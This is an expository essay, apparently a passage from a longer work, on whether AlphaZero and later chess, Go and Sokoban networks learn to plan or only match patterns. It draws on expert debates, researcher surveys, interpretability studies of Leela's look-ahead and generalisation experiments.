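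Hanson did not change his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he agreed that AlphaGo was a "lump", a bigger jump than steady progress by every research team would produce, but he thought computer science had produced lumps of that size throughout the previous 70 years. He also said that researchers in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate how varied other tasks are. He thought someone with long experience in AI would look at AlphaGo and list the assumptions that made the problem easier.

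Foom is a separate question from whether deep learning can produce a general optimiser, because a network might plan well across many fields and still improve slowly. But both arguments concern how much knowledge people have to supply. Geman and colleagues had concluded in 1992 that designers must build in the important regularities of a hard problem. AlphaGo Zero was evidence that, for Go at least, designers could leave out nearly everything experts knew about good play.

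### What chess added

After AlphaGo Zero, it was still possible that the method worked only because Go is so symmetrical. AlphaZero then used the same algorithm to learn chess, which has asymmetric rules and pieces that act across the whole board, so a lucky fit with Go could no longer explain the method's success.

In chess, AlphaZero also faced a rival that programmers had refined for decades. Far fewer people had worked on Go programs, which left more room for a sudden improvement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point to Yudkowsky in 2021 and tried to measure the jump in Go. By his estimate, Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's self-taught program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five. Some of the gain came from faster hardware, and self-play ratings tend to exaggerate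 differences, but Christiano's best guess was still that the program was about ten years ahead of the trend.

In chess, AlphaZero's margin in the 2018 match was 52 Elo points. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 150 points between version 8 and version 11, which came out a little over three years later. On those figures AlphaZero was about a year ahead of Stockfish, although draws compress Elo differences at that level. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he had no strong opinion about what the trend in chess should look like, and that DeepMind had been aiming for simpler code that did more things, rather than raw strength. The chess result therefore supported the claim that the method was general more than the claim that simple methods bring enormous jumps in performance.

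### Marcus on what DeepMind built in

Gary Marcus responded to the chess result within weeks. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate, and Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that neither it nor AlphaZero was anything of the kind. He wrote the abilities of any person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

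Here a, r and k stand for built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and e stands for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. People had given AlphaZero a search program, convolutional layers, a format for the board and the rules of the game. Marcus therefore read its success as evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with". He added that AlphaZero was close to the kind of hybrid he had been recommending, a network embedded in a more traditional program.

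Marcus's best argument compared AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari video games. That program received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had neither the rules of any game nor a tree search. DeepMind had not reported using it for Go, and Marcus suspected that the company's researchers had tried, failed and not reported it. His only evidence was that it would have been easy to try. He reasoned that if the Atari program could not have mastered Go, some of AlphaGo's strength must have come from the structure that the Atari program lacked.

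That is plausible, but the Atari program also differed from AlphaGo in its training method and in how much computing it used, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the structure contributed. Each program in DeepMind's own series had less built-in knowledge of its game than the last, and played no worse. Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* reported that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the earlier program designed specifically for Go. However, DeepMind never removed the search. The series is therefore evidence against the need for knowledge of a particular game, but it doesn't test Marcus's claim about search.

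Marcus also wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could do as well at Go in a similar training time without convolution or something that served the same function. Stockfish's current network has no convolutional layers and evaluates chess positions extremely well. This is not a clean test of his prediction, because the game is chess rather than Go and the network learned from positions that Leela's larger networks had already scored.

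Marcus pointed out that without new training or programming, AlphaZero could not play Go on a board of another size, try to lose, or say whether there are more black stones than white, all of which a person who learns Go can do. He accepted that its methods might well be enough for any two-player game without chance or hidden information in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Beyond such games, he expected each kind of problem to need its own built-in machinery, such as operations on sentence structure for language and geometric shapes for vision. That forecast has done badly, since transformers, the networks behind today's language models, handle text, images and computer code with much the same design.

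Marcus was more cautious about his case for built-in knowledge than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He called it the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem. He complained that the field had stopped looking. In a debate in October 2017, Yann LeCun had told him that none of the ten things on Marcus's list of useful starting points, which included objects, causality and sets, had to be built in. Marcus answered by citing LeCun's 1989 paper on convolution, in which LeCun had reported that generalisation improves as designers build in more knowledge of the task.

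Alex Zhu, who writes about AI, later recalled being very surprised that one general method, training a neural network on a lot of data by gradient descent, had matched or beaten people at recognising images, producing speech and playing Go. Go surprised him most, because a good player's intuitive judgement of a board condenses a lot of strategic reasoning and can change completely when one stone moves. The standard reply to people astonished by the Go results was that AlphaGo and AlphaZero combined deep learning with tree search, and that the strategic reasoning came from the search.

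This reply is right about the complete programs, but it doesn't fully explain the surprise. AlphaGo's network, playing without any search, had beaten a decent Go program in 85% of games, so some of the judgement was in the network. Training AlphaZero's network on the results of searches should, if anything, have put more of the judgement in the network.

### Kasparov and Campbell in *Science*

When DeepMind published the full chess results in December 2018, *Science* printed comments from Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Murray Campbell, who had helped to build it.

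Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, was the more enthusiastic. He recalled that Deep Blue's success had disappointed AI researchers, because it beat the world champion with fast hardware and a simple search, which taught them little about thinking. AlphaZero seemed to him to understand chess better, since it won while examining far fewer positions. He admired its preference for active pieces over extra material, which he said was like his own style. He argued that conventional programs reflect their programmers' prejudices, but AlphaZero had taught itself, so "I would say that its style reflects the truth".

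That claim is too strong, because a program trained on its own games can still have biases, and Stockfish has since become much stronger than the version AlphaZero beat while using a different kind of search. Kasparov's forecast was more cautious. He thought people might repeat the success in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated", which in practice means any field where a program can practise easily and find out how well it did. He also expected such systems to miss exceptions to their own rules, even in chess.

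Campbell said the AlphaZero work had "closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research" and advised researchers to turn to a new generation of games (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Scientific American summarised his view that board games had been a sensible place to start because both players can see everything they need to know, unlike in poker. In Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance*, he said games had been a means to an end, offering researchers "a constrained kind of environment" in which to make progress. He expected the techniques to help with more complex tasks but did not say that they already had.

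Some journalists made AlphaZero sound more general than it was. The same Popular Science article described it as one network that works for several games, but DeepMind had trained a separate network for each. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, was more exact. He told Scientific American it was "cool" that one learning algorithm could pick up the knowledge for several games by itself, provided one had 5,000 of Google's chips.

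### "The Bitter Lesson"

Three months later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning then at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that many people now associate with AlphaZero, although he did not mention the program by name. Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls, and somebody overtakes them with a general method that makes better use of computing power, which gets cheaper every year. He took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

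Sutton concluded that programmers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. His disagreement with Marcus is therefore narrower than it looks. Marcus's main example of built-in structure was tree search, which is one of the two things Sutton wanted programmers to build in. They disagreed about the rest of Marcus's list, since Sutton named space, objects and symmetries among the things programmers should leave out.

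Roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later with *A Better Lesson*. According to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), he argued that the successes Sutton credited to computing power also depended on human ingenuity, including the design of convolutional networks. Sutton had acknowledged in his essay that modern vision networks use convolution, but he described it as a small remainder of what people used to build in.

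Michael Nielsen, a writer who described himself as a non-expert outsider, checked Sutton's chess example. Deep Blue relied on massive search, examining about 200 million positions a second, but it also evaluated positions using some 8,000 features. Its builders based many of these on expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature gave a rook on a column blocked by its own pawn about half the credit it would get for an open column, if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's team said this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen concluded that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which makes it a poor example of Sutton's lesson.

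He thought AlphaZero was a much better one. He objected to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it gives no timescale. He guessed that in 1997 Deep Blue would have crushed anything built on AlphaZero's method.

A rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero's 44 million training games contained about 3.5 billion moves. It used 800 simulations to choose each move, and each simulation ran the network about once, which took around a billion multiplications, for a total of nearly 3 × 10²¹. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could do about 10¹² operations a second. Because it would have needed about a century to do this training, a programmer who wanted to beat Kasparov in the 1990s was right to consult grandmasters.

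Stockfish's later development fits parts of both accounts. Its developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in 2023, as Sutton would have predicted, but they still choose some of the network's inputs by hand. Nielsen also quoted Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thought the lesson applies mostly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In parts of physics, where researchers can state the symmetries exactly, building them in had made otherwise hopeless problems solvable. Judging a chess position relies on knowledge that even experts can't state exactly.

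In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that AlphaZero's success had surprised him, but that it pleased him because it fitted what he already believed. He especially admired how patiently it gave up material for a better position. He also said that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, had used temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent, in which a program adjusts each prediction towards its later predictions without waiting for the result. But according to DeepMind's published description, AlphaZero's value output was trained on the final result of each game.

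In the same interview, Sutton defended something close to the old objection. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he said. He argued that it finds a solution to the problems in the training data, and that when many solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours one that also works elsewhere. Where networks do generalise, he thought researchers had tinkered until they found a design that did. The random-label experiments and the work on implicit regularisation make his claim too strong for new cases of the same kind as the training data. But his position shows that someone can regard AlphaZero as a triumph for learning and search and still doubt that gradient descent produces good generalisation. His lesson is about which methods people should build, and is compatible with the view that a network will not learn to plan unless somebody adds a search.

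### How far the result should move a sceptic

Most of these writers agreed about what AlphaZero did. They disagreed about how surprising it should have been, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes that disagreement precise. Write O for the objection and E for AlphaZero's success:

P(O | E) = P(E | O) · P(O) / [P(E | O) · P(O) + P(E | not O) · P(not O)]

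P(O) is how strongly someone believed the objection beforehand, and P(E | O) is how likely the success would be if the objection were true. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and everyone in the table starts out 50% sure of the objection.

| What the person thinks | Chance of success if the objection is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief in the objection afterwards |
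|---|---|---|---|
| The success would be surprising if the objection were true | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| The success is nearly as likely either way | 0.55 | 0.6 | 48% |
| The objection says that no learned function can judge chess positions well | 0.05 | 0.6 | 8% |

In the first row, the calculation is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%. The second row represents someone like Hanson, who thinks that mastery of a few board games is weak evidence of broad ability. Only the ratio of the two chances matters, and a ratio close to one barely changes the belief.

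The third row shows that the result's significance depends heavily on how the objection is worded. AlphaZero seriously weakened the narrow claim that a fitted function can't evaluate chess positions. But if O is the claim that training alone can't produce planning, the second row is about right, because people wrote AlphaZero's search program.

Someone who had already revised their belief in the objection after AlphaGo Zero should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose AlphaGo Zero had lowered their belief from 50% to 25%. Repeating the calculation for chess with the same chances of success, 0.2 if the objection is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, would lower it to 10%. But once the method has worked for Go, success at chess is less surprising, even to someone who accepts the objection. With chances of 0.5 and 0.7, the belief falls only to about 19%.

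If Marcus's suspicion about unpublished failures is correct, the evidence is weaker still. Suppose a lab tries its method on three unrelated problems and announces only the successes. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success when the objection is right, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If each has a 60% chance when the objection is wrong, it is about 94%. A sceptic who hears of one success should then lower their confidence in the objection from 50% to 34%, rather than to 25%. DeepMind published success at all three of the board games it chose, so allowing for unpublished failures matters less for claims about board games than for claims about problems in general.

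Hardly anyone wrote down their expectations before the match, which makes it easy to decide afterwards that the result was predictable or astonishing. Yudkowsky's lost bet is an exception. Christiano later complained that Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo against Christiano's views without naming a prediction it had contradicted.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they record what many people expected on a particular date. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same event.

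| Survey | Researchers who answered | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The combined forecast for tasks moved by one year between the first two surveys, and the forecast for occupations moved to a later date. If AlphaZero had convinced the field that general AI was much closer than it had thought, the 2022 forecasts should have been much earlier than the previous ones, but they weren't. Both forecasts then moved to much earlier dates within about a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the second and third surveys, although the 2023 survey also drew on more conferences.

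This doesn't prove that AlphaZero had no effect. When progress arrives on schedule, the forecast date stays the same and the wait gets shorter, and by 2022 the researchers expected to wait 38 years instead of 45. The 2016 survey also took place after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, so its forecasts may already have reflected some of the surprise. In the six years before the next survey, researchers also saw the first large language models and a program that predicted the shapes of proteins. One discovery could have brought forecasts forward while disappointments, such as the slow arrival of self-driving cars, pushed them back.

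None of the surveys included a question about how AlphaZero had affected experts' opinions. The closest question, in 2016, was when a program would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played. Respondents typically expected this to take well over a decade. AlphaZero did not meet that condition, since it learned from tens of millions of games.

Hanson gave another reason for caution in his interview with AI Impacts. People had named much later dates for job losses than for computers being able to do the work, although machines that do the work more cheaply ought to replace workers fairly soon. The gap between the last two columns of the table reflects a similar problem. The wording of a question can move the answer by 70 years or more, so the surveys can't detect the effect of one chess match.

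### The reversals of 2023

Yudkowsky's opinion of neural networks changed in stages. In 2008 he complained that people were still selling them as a revolutionary idea after they had failed for 30 years to produce real AI, though he added that this record proved nothing about their future. His more serious objection, which differs from the claim that networks only match patterns, was that they were a dangerous basis for a powerful AI because nobody could tell how they reached their decisions.

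AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero changed Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of how quickly a simple design could improve, as he wrote at the time, but they did not convince him that deep learning would lead all the way to general AI. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he used to tell people that adding more layers to transformers would not be enough, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected the approach to go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he agreed.

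The statement about GPT-4 is good evidence of what he thought in 2023. His earlier views are less certain, because the evidence for them rests partly on memory, and his readers still argue about them. Some say his only objection to neural networks was that they were unsafe. One reader recalled a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017 in which he doubted that neural networks were the main route to general AI, but couldn't find it again.

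Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a system which only fits curves to observations can't answer questions about what would happen if somebody acted. He partly withdrew this after trying ChatGPT. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum essay, quotes at length from his September 2023 interview with *Amstat News*. Pearl said he had "had to reconsider" his proof, because he had overlooked the possibility that training text might itself contain causal information. The sentence "the drought killed the crops", for example, contains somebody's conclusion about causes, as well as a record of two things that happened together.

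He tested ChatGPT with one of his own examples, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal. He asked whether the prisoner would have survived if one soldier had held his fire. ChatGPT's first answers were off topic, but after some prompting it answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner.

Pearl's theorem about data still holds, since text is not the kind of data he had in mind. But he gave up the conclusion that such systems can't answer causal questions. The essay goes further than he did and argues that a powerful enough learner could work out causes from records of actions and their results, or by acting and observing what follows.

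When the interviewer asked about reinforcement learning, Pearl put such systems at "level one and three-fourths" of his three levels, just below a full understanding of what actions do. After many games of chess, he said, a program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But without a causal model, it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or work out what will happen if it combines two actions.

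Pearl's objection would hold for a program that only kept a table of moves and results. AlphaZero's network gives a probability to every legal move, including moves it has never tried in positions it has never seen, and its search works out the effect of one move after another. Pearl could reply that the rules of chess are the causal model he was asking for, and that AlphaZero did not have to learn them.

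## Chess networks that play without a search program

One way to test whether a network like AlphaZero's does more than match patterns is to switch off its hand-written search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a tournament in which DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. The network processed each position once and played the move with the highest probability.

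The network alone was rated 3,055, against 5,185 for the complete program with five seconds of search per move. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the complete program. But it was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and that version ran a tree search on 176 graphics cards.

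Commenters on AI forums disagree about how much the search contributes. Some say the playing strength comes almost entirely from the network and the search only catches an occasional blunder, so a larger network trained for longer could manage without it. Others reply that AlphaGo Zero's network was not very strong by itself. The rating gap supports the second group's claim about that network, but it is little evidence about larger ones. Search also contributed to the bare network's play, because the network had trained on the results of searches.

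### A network trained to predict Stockfish's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a larger network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds a move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They converted each score s, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

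win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 s))

A one-pawn advantage is scored as a 59% chance of winning, and a five-pawn advantage as 86%. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict this percentage from a text description of the position and the move. To play, a short program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted percentage.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other programs, some with search switched off.

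| Player | Elo in the tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations a move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | 95.4% |
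| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added between 440 and 693 points, depending on the engine and on which output played alone. The value output already has one move of look-ahead, because a program must use it to evaluate the result of each legal move. Better training can close some of this gap. Leela's policy output, without search, came within 180 points of AlphaZero with search.

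The new network received only the current position, so it couldn't tell when it was about to repeat one for the third time, which allows a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network rated a mate in three no higher than a mate in five and could switch between plans without finishing either. They worked around this by having Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five were rated above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help from a search program, though only in games that were practically won.

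The network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The network reproduced most of the benefit of Stockfish's search without running a search itself. But it learned entirely from Stockfish's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training can produce planning when no one has written a planner to copy.

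### Why good moves don't settle the question

When a network finds a move that people find by calculation, it may have calculated too, or it may have recognised something about the position. In the endgame where Black's king catches the pawn on a5 from e5 but not from f5, experienced players can imagine a square instead of counting moves. One side of the square runs from the pawn to the end of the board, so its corners are a5, a8, d8 and d5. If the king can step into this square, it catches the pawn. This rule gives the same answer as counting, without any look-ahead.

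A network with enough rules like this could play much as a searching program does. Pattern recognition can even do better than search in some positions, such as a fortress, where the side with less material can't be dislodged. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, shows a network without search finding the only move that holds a fortress and correctly evaluating the position as a draw. Searching further ahead helps little in a fortress, because nothing much changes however many moves a program examines.

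A network is a function fitted to data, but that description doesn't say how the network computes the function, so it doesn't rule out a search inside the network. Some writers on AI think it is a mistake even to look for one, and compare expecting to find an optimiser in a network to expecting a car's wheels to be made of little cars. But the same function can be computed in very different ways. The product of two six-digit numbers can be looked up in a table of about 800 billion entries, or worked out by long multiplication, a method that fits on a page. A system that had room for only a million numbers and still got every product right would have to be calculating them.

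Looking ahead is so useful in chess that gradient descent might similarly find parameters that do it. The amount of lookahead would be limited, because the network runs each layer once per position, whereas AlphaZero's search can run the whole network hundreds of times. Ruoss and colleagues tested small versions of their network with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Networks with two layers solved 55% of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81%, while 32 layers brought no further gain. We would expect extra layers to help if the network calculated in stages, but recognising a complicated pattern can also take several stages. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's internal computations to tell which it is doing.

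### Finding a later move inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each square of the board and updates them in each of its 15 layers. The researchers used 22,500 Lichess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

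In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move if each player's turn counts as one. A network that looked ahead would have to represent something about h4 before choosing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested for this in three ways.

The researchers made a copy of each position with a small change, such as an extra piece, that spoiled the winning move. They ran the network on both versions, then replaced the activations on one square of the original with those from the altered copy. They measured the effect as the fall in log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave the winning move. Replacing the activations on the third move's square in the tenth layer lowered this by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares of the first move and the altered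 piece, the most important other square in each puzzle lowered it by only 0.55 on average.

Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Its connections form a 64-by-64 table of numbers, and setting only the number for those two squares to zero did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero. In over 10% of the puzzles, that one change would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.

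Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. Given the square of the first move, it identified the square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't calculating the moves itself.

These results are strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in difficult tactical puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network searches, because they had not tested whether it compares different lines of play.

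### The case for patterns

A critic replied on a forum in 2024 that Leela might have learned only patterns that span several moves. A pattern such as "knight sacrifice on g6, then rook to h4" must include the rook's ability to reach h4, so Leela's activations would contain information about the third move in that case too. He argued that an algorithm works on unfamiliar positions, while a network needs many examples to learn each pattern.

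He tested Leela on chess problems invented by composers, whose positions look unlike those in ordinary games. He checked 54,424 problems and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela's network chose that move in slightly more than half. He reasoned that if the network had found a forced win, its value output should also put the chance of winning close to 100%. But that estimate averaged about 40% when the network chose correctly and 30% when it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell almost to zero even if the network picked the winning move. The network also solved long mates more often than short ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates.

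One of Jenner's team answered that these problems were probably too hard, which would make many of the correct first moves lucky guesses. For this reason, the team had discarded puzzles whose first move a weaker network could find. The critic objected that such filtering invites the accusation of choosing convenient cases. By the end, the researcher thought that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic conceded that his results fitted a mixture of pattern recognition and some look-ahead.

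The low estimates are good evidence that Leela's value output doesn't carry out a reliable search for checkmate. They are weaker evidence about the policy output, which Jenner and colleagues had studied, because it could use information that the value output doesn't use.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, detected information in the network about the fifth move and, more faintly, the seventh. The attention head that carried information from the third move to the first also seemed to do so for these later moves, which suggests a reusable procedure rather than a separate pattern for each depth. But the head's importance varied with the kind of position and was greater when a checkmate was coming. In 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines, altering the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of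 the other, which is some evidence that it compares alternatives. Cruz wrote that he could not determine whether this was "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

### Positions unlike those in training

One way to apply the critic's distinction is to test a network on positions excluded from its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the move Stockfish would choose. They removed from the training data every position that could arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the network on such positions. They also tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows, and on invented positions with up to 15 white knights. Nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move.

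| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the excluded kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned more about the rules than a list of familiar boards, since it usually made legal moves even in positions with 15 knights. It chose moves well in puzzles of the excluded kind but not in the strangest positions. Part of the decline is harmless, because several moves may be equally good. In Chess960, 88.8% of its choices were among Stockfish's top ten. With many knights and rooks, however, only 13.8% were, about what random choice would achieve with 70 legal moves. A search program doesn't have this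 problem, because it can work out the consequences of moves in unfamiliar positions. In full games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search.

### Winning moves that Leela finds and drops

In ordinary chess, Leela's look-ahead can find the winning move and the network can still choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each of Leela's layers into its output stage to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final layer did not. In 45.6% of these puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

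Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, but Leela usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to favour safe moves, so they adjusted its activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously dropped.

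*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. The paper traces the error to features that gave too much weight to defending a pawn.

A search program that finds a forced checkmate plays it, because no other move can score higher. In Leela's network, the result of look-ahead is only one influence on the move, and a habit that works well in most games can outweigh it.

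### Planning in Sokoban

The chess networks all learned from the results of searches, so a sceptic could say that they had copied planning supplied by people. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban without search results to learn from. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps, with no search program or built-in model of the game. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

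Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The predictions formed routes across the board. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes abandoned one that was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the routes became more accurate and the network solved more levels. These benefits emerged at about the same stage of training as the routes.

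To test whether the routes controlled the moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes. They altered the activations so that the network represented the short path as one it would never use. Depending on the layer, the player then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Attempts to redirect a box succeeded less often, 56% to 81% of the time.

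This is the best evidence against the premise that programmers have to build in planning, because the network learned to plan from rewards alone. Its designers did help by giving it a memory grid that matches the board and having it run its layers three times before every step, which suits a plan that improves gradually. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a plainer network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network would learn to plan in any environment.

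### Are these networks mesa-optimisers?

The Sokoban network comes closest to being a mesa-optimiser (a trained network that runs its own search) because it forms routes, drops some that won't work and acts on the rest. But an optimiser in the narrow sense also needs an internal objective, and Bush and colleagues did not identify a score that the network uses to rank its routes. Their evidence that it evaluates routes comes mostly from inspecting examples. Leela's network looks ahead and sometimes represents two lines at once, but nobody has shown that it scores them and picks the better one.

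A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training, and Leela's behaviour on its dropped puzzles looks a little like such a mismatch. Sandmann and colleagues tested those puzzles with the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The training objective therefore favoured the winning move, but the network chose a safer one. This doesn't mean that the network has a separate goal of safety. The puzzles are unusual positions that probably never came up in training, and a preference for safe moves would have worked well in the games it trained on.

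## Game-playing systems that fail on unfamiliar situations

Games are good for testing the premise that networks generalise only near their examples, because researchers know which situations a program trained on and can try it on others. The results partly support the premise. Networks can learn to handle new situations of a familiar kind if their training is varied enough, but even very strong ones can fail badly on situations that were very rare in training.

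### New levels of a familiar video game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin at the right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many each network practised on. Every network trained for 256 million steps and then played levels it had not trained on.

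| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

This is overfitting in the strict sense, since the same generator made all the levels. The gap between training levels and new ones shrank from 33 percentage points to almost nothing, but only with thousands of training levels. In randomly generated mazes, networks trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

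Results from a harder version of CoinRun suggest that networks trained on more levels learned something more general, and did better on new levels not only because those levels were more likely to resemble ones in training. Networks trained on 409,600 levels averaged 15.2 points on their own training levels, while those trained on 1,600 averaged 10.4. If the networks had been memorising levels, a larger collection should have made training harder. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that varied levels made the networks more likely to learn skills that carry over between levels.

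AlphaZero trained under conditions like those in the table's last row, because nearly every position was new. None of these tests changed the game itself, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested programs on over 200 variations of Atari games, with changes such as different colours or simpler rules. People typically adjust to these changes easily, but many of the programs did not. Programs that used symbolic rules also largely failed, so the weakness isn't unique to neural networks.

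### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

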